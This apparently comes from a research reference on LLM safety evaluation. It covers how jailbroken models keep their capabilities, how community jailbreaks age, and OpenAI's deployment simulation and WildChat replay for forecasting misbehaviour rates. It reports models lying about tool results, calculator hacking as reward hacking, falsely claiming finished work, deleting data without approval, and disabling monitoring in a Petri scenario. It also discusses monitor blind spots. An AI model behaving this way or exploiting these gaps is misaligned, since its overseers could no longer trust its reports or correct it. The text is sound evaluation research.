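Jailbreaking can reduce a model's capability, but that is less reassuring than it used to be. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and found that stronger models lost less capability. Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting lost very little under nearly all the attacks. Losses tended to persist on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning. The study used harmless biology questions as a stand-in for harmful ones and assumed that the results carry over.

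The grader therefore affects $F_a$ in the mixture formula as much as the choice of attacks does. Comparing community-made and researcher-made attacks is fair only if the same grader judges both.

### Old attacks on new models

Posted jailbreaks stay online after developers find ways to block them. Shen and colleagues tried the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on June's and 10% on November's. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with a blocked jailbreak, which suggests it recognised the jailbreaks themselves.

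A low failure rate on an old collection can therefore be misleading. When Shen and colleagues made small changes to the wording of the prompts, the average success rate on the November version of the model rose from 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The model had improved more at resisting the exact prompts in the collection than at resisting slightly reworded versions. Three obscure jailbreaks from outside the main groups also still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

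Piet and colleagues measured the same ageing in jailbreak detectors. A detector they trained on the first month of their data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% about nine months later. The jailbreaks changed slowly enough that retraining the detector each week on its own labels largely prevented this increase. However, their new jailbreaks came mostly from votes on a single website, and attackers who change tactics in private could do so faster.

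Later studies found lower success rates for community attacks. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports that attacks from Discord succeeded 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for GitHub. The Discord attacks succeeded more often on Claude models (3.9%) than on OpenAI's (1.6%), so a collection's difficulty depends on the model being tested. These rates aren't directly comparable with Shen and colleagues' 69% because the studies used different prompts and procedures.

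Attacks made by researchers also become outdated. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. But small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they couldn't follow the attacks' complicated instructions. If a developer replaces a small model with a more capable one, attacks that used to fail may start to work.

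A developer still has reason to keep blocked jailbreaks in a test set, since a later model might become vulnerable to them again. But an estimate of $F_a$ should weight these prompts by how often attackers currently use them, and that weight may be close to zero.

### Comparing two collections of attacks

Precision and recall can also compare two collections of attacks. With community jailbreaks as the reference and researcher-made attacks as the test set, a sensible procedure would be:

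1. Split each attack into its reusable text and the harmful request inside it, and compare the two parts separately. Otherwise, unrelated attacks can match because they concern the same crime. Piet and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for a similar split and found it 95% accurate.
2. Merge near-copies within each collection, keeping a record of how often each attack occurs.
3. Draw equal numbers of attacks from both collections and convert them to embeddings.
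4. Calculate precision and recall, then do the same for two random halves of each collection to get a baseline.
5. Recalculate recall with each community jailbreak weighted by its estimated use.

Suppose a researchers' test set and a collection of community jailbreaks each contain 500 distinct attacks. If 150 of the researchers' attacks resemble a community jailbreak, precision is 30%. If 100 of the community jailbreaks resemble a researcher's attack, recall is 20%. But if those 100 include the most widely copied jailbreaks and account for 70% of all uses, recall weighted by use is 70%, and the 20% figure greatly understates how closely the researchers' set matches real attacks.

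The embedding would need checking first, because it might match a jailbreak with any story about characters in a game. When Shen and colleagues mapped their prompts, most of the jailbreaks lay close to harmless role-play requests. One way to check is to add a few hundred harmless role-play prompts to the researchers' set and count how many are matched.

None of these studies reports precision and recall between community and researcher-made attacks. *WildTeaming at Scale* comes close, but it reports only the number of tactics in each source, not how many the community jailbreaks and the automated attacks share. Researchers often don't publish the data needed to calculate this overlap. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that papers typically don't report which prompts succeed under several versions of the same attack, let alone under different attacks.

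*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) measures overlap between two research datasets. Its jailbreak detector was trained on WildGuardMix and tested on WildJailbreak, both of which draw on WildChat. To check whether this shared source had inflated the results, the researchers selected 412 test prompts that shared few word pairs with the training data and used types of attack missing from it. All the detection methods scored two to three points lower on these prompts, so the overlap had only a small effect on those detectors. The test doesn't show whether either dataset resembles what attackers currently send. A company could check that by comparing the datasets with recent attacks from its own logs.

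## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A company can also use its own logged conversations as the test set, giving them to a new model before release and grading the replies. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. In a study published in June 2026, Williams and colleagues tried it on the GPT-5 models and compared the forecasts with each model's behaviour after release. This directly tested whether prompts that resemble traffic predict failure rates better than prompts selected for difficulty.

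Three of the researchers had published a forerunner in December 2025, *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, the earlier work could predict whether a behaviour would become much more common, which is a weaker claim than predicting its rate.

### How a simulation works

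Suppose a company now runs model Y and wants to know how model X will behave. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives a "prefix", and delete the rest.
2. Have X write the next reply to each prefix.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
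4. Add any new kinds to the list, settle on a fixed grader for each kind, and record the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
5. If the company releases X, run the same graders on X's real traffic and compare.

The rate at which X misbehaves when it continues conversations from Y's traffic is $r(X\to Y)$, and its rate in actual use is $R(X)$. The forecast is that $R(X)$ will equal $r(X\to Y)$. The test distribution Q is a recent sample of the deployment distribution P.

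X writes only one reply per conversation, and Y wrote the earlier replies in the prefix, so the simulation can't show whether X's own earlier replies would have led the conversation elsewhere. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

### The traffic and the misbehaviours

The study used ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" versions of four models, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out OpenAI employees and users of Codex, the company's coding agent, as well as the business accounts, temporary chats, file attachments and API requests mentioned earlier. Software removed identifying details before the researchers used the conversations.

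| Model in use | Conversations from | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Aug 7 – Nov 11, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | Nov 12 – Dec 9, 2025 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 11, 2025 – Jan 31, 2026 | 200,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 12 – 26, 2026 | 700,000 |

Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the study concern content, such as harassment, extremism and encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The grader labelled only the final reply of each real or simulated conversation. The forecasts are for the model without OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expects users to see fewer violations than forecast.

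### Two rival forecasts

The first alternative to the simulation is Challenging Prompts, an evaluation that OpenAI reports in its system cards. Like the simulation, it uses prompts from real traffic, but OpenAI picked conversations in which its existing models had responded badly. It covers nine of the content categories.

Models fail far more often on Challenging Prompts than in real use. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed replies to 21% of the harassment prompts, compared with a rate of 0.06% in traffic. To forecast GPT-5.4's traffic rate in each category, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the scores and traffic rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used it to predict the rate from GPT-5.4's score. A forecast based on three points is fragile, and OpenAI did not design the prompts to estimate rates.

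The other rival is simpler. It predicts that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one did.

### Which way each rate moved

A developer may mostly want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. The simulation answers this by comparing a simulated rate for the old model with one for the new model, and Challenging Prompts by comparing the two models' scores. Williams and colleagues focus on rates that changed by at least 1.5 times after release. The table counts correct predictions for the nine categories that both methods cover:

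| Change of model | Simulation, large changes | Challenging Prompts, large changes | Simulation, all changes | Challenging Prompts, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Total | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

In the main result, which pools three model updates, the simulation got 12 of 13 large changes right (92%) and Challenging Prompts got 7 (54%). A forum summary by Williams and colleagues presents this as a finding of the GPT-5.4 study. For the first two updates, the researchers ran the simulation after the outcomes were known. On GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation got all four large changes right and Challenging Prompts got two, but the two methods tied across all nine categories.

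The simulation's lead of five correct predictions comes from only two categories. Three of the five are in extremism, where GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all passed every challenging prompt. Their scores were therefore tied each time, and the researchers counted a tie as a wrong prediction. The other two are in violent wrongdoing (help with violent crime), where Challenging Prompts twice predicted the wrong direction. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 predictions right and Challenging Prompts got 7 of 10.

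Counting ties as errors is reasonable, since a test that every model passes can't detect a rise in failures. But a larger or harder set of extremism prompts might have fixed the problem without simulation. The next model, GPT-5.5, failed 7.5% of the prompts in the same category, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times. Some of these changes were so small that their direction hardly matters. For example, self-harm violations fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

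### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's "symmetric multiplicative error" by dividing the larger of the predicted and actual rates by the smaller, so 2× means off by a factor of two in either direction. They first add half a case to each count so that a count of zero doesn't make the ratio infinite. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5× across its GPT-5-series predictions. The correlation between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates was 0.91 for the 60 pairs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

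Both figures are less impressive than they sound, because some categories of behaviour occur a hundred times as often as others. Any forecast that roughly identifies the common ones will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the paper's category figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates, with a median error of about 1.5× for both.

The two forecasts succeed in different places. These are some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies:

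| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Simulation's error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Mentioning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2× | 4.7× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
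| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The first row is the method's best result. GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The last row is its worst result. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, but it tripled.

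Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had a smaller error than a no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5×, and in only 3 of the other 9. But a no-change forecast's error is the size of the change, so singling out the categories that changed most favours the simulation. A developer also can't know before release which categories will change most.

### The preregistered tests

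The researchers preregistered their forecasts and hypotheses for GPT-5.4, filing them in a public registry before looking at the outcomes. They predicted that the simulation would beat the no-change forecast and would also beat Challenging Prompts in the nine categories where a comparison was possible.

The tests score each forecast by its negative log-likelihood. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability $p$, and graders then flag $K$ of $N$ replies, the score is

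$$-\frac1N\Big[K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)\Big].$$

Lower scores are better, and forecasting the true rate gives the lowest score on average. Errors on common behaviours raise the score much more than errors on rare ones. The forecast for extremism was too low by a factor of 3.5 (1.3 per 100,000 against an actual 4.6), and the forecast for fabricated facts was too low by a factor of 2.5. Relative to a perfect forecast, the error on fabricated facts raises the score roughly 40 times as much as the error on extremism.

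The forecasts went through three versions. The researchers registered the first on March 6, 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes in their inputs and corrected them. The table gives the number of categories in which the simulation scored better, with the p-value for its average score:

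| Version | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20 | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if each category were equally likely to favour either forecast. The first hypothesis failed in every version. In the final version, the simulation's average score was slightly worse than the no-change forecast's.

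Three behaviours largely determine that result. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking count heavily against the simulation, while lying about tools counts heavily for it. Excluding only fabricated facts would put the simulation ahead on average, and excluding only lying about tools would put it much further behind. Because there are just 20 categories and a few dominate the score, the test could easily have gone either way, so it is weak evidence either for or against the method.

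The advantage over Challenging Prompts is also less certain than p = 0.047 suggests. Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made two corrections after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections favored the competing forecasts. One strengthened the Challenging Prompts forecasts. The other fixed the rate of GPT-5.2's fabricated facts, which had been mistyped as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 and had made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones made before the updated simulation, didn't reach significance on either test.

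The paper's figures also imply that, in the same nine categories, the no-change forecast beat Challenging Prompts by about 95% as much as the simulation did. Most of the simulation's margin in the second comparison therefore reflects how poorly the fitted lines estimate rates. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt, so the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 11.4, much closer to GPT-5.2's rate of 13.3.

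### Where the errors came from

Calculator hacking is a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model does what earned reward in training but not what its developers wanted.

The 21-fold error could have two causes. Users might have brought different conversations to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-5.2, or the model might have behaved differently in the simulation than in the product. To separate them, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own traffic. The error then splits into two factors:

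$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{R(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{R(5.4)}.$$

The first factor measures prefix shift because it compares one model on two sets of prefixes in the same simulated environment. The second measures environment mismatch because it compares the simulation with real use on the same traffic. In the notation from the start of this reference, prefix shift is a difference between Q and P, and environment mismatch is a difference in $f$, the chance that a given input produces a failure.

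The mismatch caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5×, so for calculator hacking the environment alone must account for an error of at least 8×. The researchers suspect the main reason was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, which they say they have since fixed. It makes sense that calculator hacking, a misuse of the browser tool, would be sensitive to such a difference.

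This supports the idea that resemblance predicts behaviour, since the part of the forecast that depended on old prompts was fairly accurate. But the evidence comes from one change of model, between two releases of the same product a few months apart. The two sources of error can also cancel out. If old prefixes double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right only by coincidence, and the next one may be wrong.

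A developer can partly correct for a mismatch that affects both models equally. In the simulation, GPT-5.2 had 37.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies, compared with an actual rate of 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. Multiplying GPT-5.2's actual rate by the simulated change gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or 54.4, which is much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4. But across all nine categories, this correction improves four forecasts, worsens three and leaves two about the same. It wouldn't have fixed a forecast like the one for sexual content, where the simulated rate fell and the actual rate rose.

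### Rates that move while the model stays the same

Misbehaviour rates also vary from week to week within one deployment. Williams and colleagues found that the typical category's rate varied more within a deployment than between one model and the next. Differences between models exceeded those within a deployment only for the categories that varied most.

Part of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI, which changes ChatGPT's standing instructions and other settings during a deployment. Because of this variation, neither the last model nor the new one has a single fixed rate. GPT-5.4's outcomes come from days 7 to 21 after release, and the same forecast could be more or less accurate for the following month.

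Fresh conversations may also make better prefixes. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31, almost six weeks before the GPT-5.4 measurements began. The researchers had used a long window to get broader coverage and smooth out seasonal effects, but they now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

### Whether replay reduces coverage to sample size and auditing

Williams and colleagues argue for replay on the grounds that coverage then depends largely on simulating enough conversations and noticing the misbehaviour in them. OpenAI adds that coverage improves with more computing power rather than more manual work writing evaluations.

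Replaying real conversations means nobody has to guess in advance what users will ask. A pharmacy that replayed its own log would test the model on parents giving weights in pounds, even if nobody had thought to write that case. But more replays reduce only random error. If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, 100,000 replays will produce about 10 cases, give or take 3, and a million will produce about 100, give or take 10. If the simulated environment halves the rate, the estimate from a million replays will be more precise but still about half the true rate.

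The study uses the same graders for the forecast and the outcome, so grading errors affect both. Suppose a behaviour truly occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and a grader catches 90% of cases but also flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies. It will flag about 14.5 replies per 100,000, of which 10 are false alarms. A simulation could predict that flagged rate perfectly without accurately predicting the true rate. If the true rate doubled, the flagged rate would rise only to 19, an increase of about 31%.

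OpenAI believes that removing personal details from conversations may have led graders to wrongly flag responses as containing fabricated facts, possibly more often for one model than another. Graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and will miss deception that this text doesn't reveal. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol.

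**Unfamiliar misbehaviour.** To find new problems, auditors have to recognise behaviour that nobody has described. Williams and colleagues found that their audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have revealed calculator hacking before release. It is the only significant new misalignment they know of in this ChatGPT traffic. The result is encouraging, but it covers one fairly common behaviour, which they already knew about when they ran the audit.

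Their third preregistered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate above about 0.003%. The audit of real conversations found none. The threshold follows from the sample of about 700,000. A behaviour at that rate would occur about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs 10 times or more, which one success with calculator hacking doesn't establish.

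An experiment in the GPT-5.5 card gives some idea of how well an audit detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, though it tested a monitor for coding agents. The monitor scores misbehaviour from 0 to 4. OpenAI took examples of known misbehaviour, removed the description of the relevant category from the monitor's instructions and ran it again. Of the traffic that had scored 3, 95% still scored at least 2, but less than half still scored 3. Human reviewers mainly read traffic that scores 3 or 4, so they would probably miss many of the unfamiliar cases that the monitor still detected.

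Old conversations can't contain requests that people will only make once a new model can handle them. If a release lets ChatGPT book flights, replaying last month's conversations won't show what happens when users ask it to. World events and seasons also change the mix of requests. Williams and colleagues warn that they haven't shown that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

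A model that misreads uploaded contracts, or misbehaves only under a business customer's instructions, could pass this simulation at any sample size, because the researchers left out both kinds of conversation. Very rare failures will probably not appear either, as with any random sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Later releases

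OpenAI has used the method for several models, and its published forecasts show how much a change in measurement can affect the results. The GPT-5.4 card predicted that 99.9534% of replies would not violate the harassment policy, which is 46.6 violations per 100,000. The GPT-5.5 card predicted about 56 for that model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) then predicted 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also reported no significant change in harassment between simulations of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So most of the apparent sixfold improvement must come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment, including the merging of its hate and harassment evaluations.

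The same changes meant that OpenAI couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, so the July card adds no new score to the one for GPT-5.4. OpenAI says it will make such checks a priority. It had already acknowledged in April that its estimates sometimes had significant biases.

The card contains some evidence that the simulation has improved. When GPT-5.5 continued conversations from its own traffic, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI judged the disallowed-content errors mostly consistent with random noise, but several of the misaligned-behaviour errors too large to be explained that way. These figures measure only error from the simulated environment, so they exclude any error from changes in what users ask.

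The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol found no calculator hacking. An earlier forecast of the same behaviour was 21 times too low, so this result is reassuring only if the repairs to the simulation worked.

For internal coding work, a simulation with imitated tools predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its own staff's use of the model. It has since run more than 54,000 internal coding tasks through GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many flags for the more severe misbehaviour as Sol.

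Deployment simulation hasn't replaced the harder tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update for new versions of Sol and a smaller model, reports results on Challenging Prompts but has no section on simulation. It does include a case where a hard test and real use gave different results. In long conversations with simulated, adversarial users, the share of acceptable replies about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous ChatGPT model to 90.1% for Sol, but online experiments showed no increase in bad replies about self-harm. Either the new weakness appears only under pressure that ordinary users rarely apply, or the experiments were too small to detect it. OpenAI says it is investigating.

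### What outsiders can check

The conversations are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the sample was random or that the graders were right. But the registration is public, and the paper gives the forecast and outcome for every GPT-5.4 category, so anyone can recompute the scores. The paper's dates are slightly inconsistent. It dates the first registration to March 6, before the release, but its measurement window opened on March 12, seven days after the release, which would put the release on March 5. The discrepancy hardly matters for the results, since the team saw no outcomes until April.

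The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* is less careful than the paper. It repeats the 92% and 54% but mentions neither the failed comparison with "no change" nor the error on calculator hacking. In *GPT-5.6*, independent commentator thezvi welcomes OpenAI's shift of attention from challenging prompts to actual traffic, because for most kinds of disallowed content he worries more about typical performance than about adversarial prompts. His argument is about what to measure, so it doesn't depend on whether the forecasts are accurate.

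Testing the forecasts' accuracy independently would require another company's logs or a public log. Williams and colleagues tried a public log themselves by replaying conversations from WildChat, and the forecasts were less accurate than those from the private log but still informative.

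## Whether public chat logs can stand in for private traffic

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can replay WildChat, whose users agreed to let researchers publish their chats. In June 2026, OpenAI published two tests of how well this works, one in a section of Williams and colleagues' deployment-simulation paper and the other in Sheahan and Carroll's blog post about their WildChat sample. Both teams could check their results against the real failure rates, which an outsider wouldn't have.

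### The two tests

Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply to every conversation in their random sample of about 100,000. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, 11 of them prohibited content and eight misaligned behaviour. The researchers then compared each model's failure rates with those in its own ChatGPT traffic, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. A failure with a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations.

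The paper uses the same method on three of the five models.

| | Paper | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Size of errors | 2.44× on average | 95% of predictions within about 11× |
| Comparing models | Picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time | Average rank correlation of 0.57 |
| Misaligned behaviour, grader sees reasoning | 2.5× on average | 3.6× on average |
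| Misaligned behaviour, grader doesn't | 3.1× on average | 4.0× on average |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the additional models. For misaligned behaviour, the average error for o3 and GPT-5 would have to be 5× or 6× to raise the overall figure from 2.5× to 3.6×. The post's list of failures also differs slightly from the paper's. It adds biological risk and omits two categories.

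In the paper, recent private conversations gave better forecasts than WildChat, with an average error of 1.75×. This fits the idea that prompts closer to real traffic predict failure rates better. However, WildChat is also two to three years old and comes from a different website, so the result doesn't show which difference matters most.

### How accurate the estimates are

The paper's averages are probably geometric means, which give very large errors less influence than ordinary means do. Its category figures for GPT-5.4 give a geometric mean error of 1.75× for private replay but an ordinary mean error of 2.6×, because the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low.

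An average error of 2.44× is only moderately impressive when compared with a simpler forecast. Guessing 24 failures per 100,000 replies for every category would have given a geometric mean error of about 3.4× on GPT-5.4, with 19 of the 20 guesses within 11×. This guess benefits from hindsight, since choosing 24 takes some knowledge of the typical rate. It would also do worse on the post's data, where rates span four orders of magnitude.

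Using GPT-5.2's rates to predict GPT-5.4's would have been even more accurate, with an error of about 1.8×. Outsiders can make this kind of forecast only if the company publishes the old model's rates, as OpenAI has now done for GPT-5.4. Where such rates exist, they may be a better starting point than WildChat for behaviours that are unlikely to change much in the new model.

WildChat helps distinguish common failures from rare ones, which a constant guess cannot do. In the post, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 for private replay in the paper. The slope of the best-fit line was 1.2, so the predictions were roughly proportional to the real rates.

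For any single type of failure, the uncertainty is still large. Suppose an outside group replays 100,000 WildChat conversations through a new model and finds 12 replies that encourage a user's delusions. Sampling error is about 3.5 replies either way. But if the post's 95% range applies, the rate in real traffic could be from about 1 to 130 per 100,000. Replaying more conversations would reduce only the sampling error.

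### Comparing one model with another

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category, once by their WildChat rates and once by their real rates. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.57 across 18 categories. With five models, swapping first and third place gives a correlation of 0.6, so the typical error was about that large. In a permutation test, this much agreement was very unlikely to arise by chance.

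The paper's 63.9% accuracy on pairs of models is also better than chance, but comparisons based on WildChat were still wrong more than a third of the time. That error rate is too high to say confidently that one model is safer than another in a particular category, especially when the models' rates are close.

WildChat can reveal faults that don't appear in its original conversations. When GPT-5.1 continued WildChat conversations, calculator hacking occurred at about the same rate as in ChatGPT, so the users' old questions were evidently enough to trigger it.

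### Grading without the model's reasoning

When OpenAI's grader checks for misaligned behaviour, it has access to the model's private reasoning, which outside evaluators usually can't see. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5× to 3.1× in the paper and from 3.6× to 4.0× in the post. The paper's difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.115), but the test covered so few categories that it could easily have missed a real loss of accuracy.

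The average also obscures differences between types of failure. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents doubtful information as certain. This failure is understandably hard to grade from the reply alone, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning expressed doubt. "Fabricated facts" should have a similar problem, since OpenAI defines it as presenting something as true after indicating in the reasoning that it isn't. An outsider could count false statements instead, but that would measure a different failure.

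### The gap for agent-like use

WildChat's worst results came in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents:

- misrepresenting whether work is complete
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others.

The likely reason is low recall. WildChat has so few long tasks with tools that a model rarely has the chance to lie about a tool's results or claim to have finished early. Suppose 2% of a product's replies come in long tasks with tools, and the model falsely claims to have finished in 5% of those replies and 0.02% of all others. The overall rate is about 0.12%, but a log without any such tasks would give 0.02%, a sixth of the true rate, and reweighting couldn't correct the error.

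The 37× figure probably depends on a few enormous errors. Five models and 19 categories give at most 95 predictions, 30 of them in the agent-related categories. If 95% of the predictions were within 11×, only about five could be further off. Even if all five were agent-related, their errors would have to average more than 150× for the agent-related average to reach 37×. An error that large could occur if, for example, a failure appeared once in the WildChat replays but 200 times per 100,000 replies in ChatGPT. So WildChat may be tolerable for most of these predictions but useless for a few, and an outsider wouldn't know which.

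Poor tool simulation could also explain some of the problem. When OpenAI replayed private conversations through GPT-5.4, errors averaged 4.7× in the same six categories and 1.7× in the others. Calculator hacking accounts for this difference, and the simulation software probably caused most of the calculator hacking error. But the difference is less than threefold, so most of the 37-fold gap more likely comes from WildChat's lack of agent-like conversations.

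Even this test involved relatively little agent use, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, which has far fewer agent conversations than Codex. The results therefore don't show how well WildChat would substitute for a coding agent's traffic.

### Agreement with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also tried WildChat on other companies' models. They gave 10,000 prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They gave the judge no list of failures to look for, since companies disagree about what models should refuse. Each model's score was the share of its replies that the judge flagged.

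They compared these scores with results from Petri, an auditing tool that works very differently. A person writes a short description of a scenario, and an "auditor" model acts it out by playing the user and making up the results of any tool calls (Anthropic, *Petri*, 2025). A judge model then scores the conversation. In one scenario, an AI system at a hospital finds a memo revealing that administrators shut down systems that recommend expensive treatments. It also finds a setting that would switch off the monitoring. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

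The Petri results came from a chart in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), an essay by Leike, a researcher at Anthropic. Some points on the chart had no labels, so Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models' names from their release dates. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, with a rank correlation of 0.973. The two methods ranked the models in the same order in 53 of the 55 pairs, as would happen if one model moved two places and the rest kept their order.

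Everyday questions from 2023 and staged emergencies show a surprising amount of agreement, given that they differ in wording as well as subject. In Anthropic's comparison, Petri's auditor used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the WildChat and Petri results and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency to behave safely that carries over to high-stakes situations. In that case, a test on public chats could provide some evidence about dangers that don't appear in the chats. The more cautious explanation is that common faults, such as hallucinating or complying too readily, largely determine Petri's overall score. The agreement would then show that both methods measure general quality, and a good WildChat score would be little evidence of how a model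 behaves in an emergency.

Petri's design makes the cautious explanation plausible. Its standard version scores 36 aspects of behaviour, some highly correlated, and includes a catch-all called "misaligned behavior". According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the absolute scores depend on how many scenarios could draw out each behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary".

Comparing the WildChat ranking with each of Petri's scores separately would help settle the question. If the ranking predicted self-preservation and attempts to escape oversight even among models with similar rates of ordinary faults, that would support the general-tendency explanation. Models with uneven records would be the most useful for this test. Anthropic found, for instance, that Grok 4 took unrequested actions and then misrepresented them more often than any other model it tested. Sheahan and Carroll's judge also described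 each problem it found, so they could remove the ordinary faults from the WildChat scores and check whether the agreement remains.

**Release dates.** Both rankings may also partly reflect the models' ages. Leike describes large improvements in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google during 2025, and Petri 2.0 found newer models better on most measures. Two tests that both favour newer models will agree even if they have little else in common. If each ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with release date, the correlation between them after adjusting for date would be

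$$\frac{0.973-0.95^2}{1-0.95^2}\approx0.72.$$

With correlations of 0.98, it would be only about 0.32. These inputs are invented, but anyone with the two rankings and the release dates could calculate the real figure.

### Why other safety tests disagree

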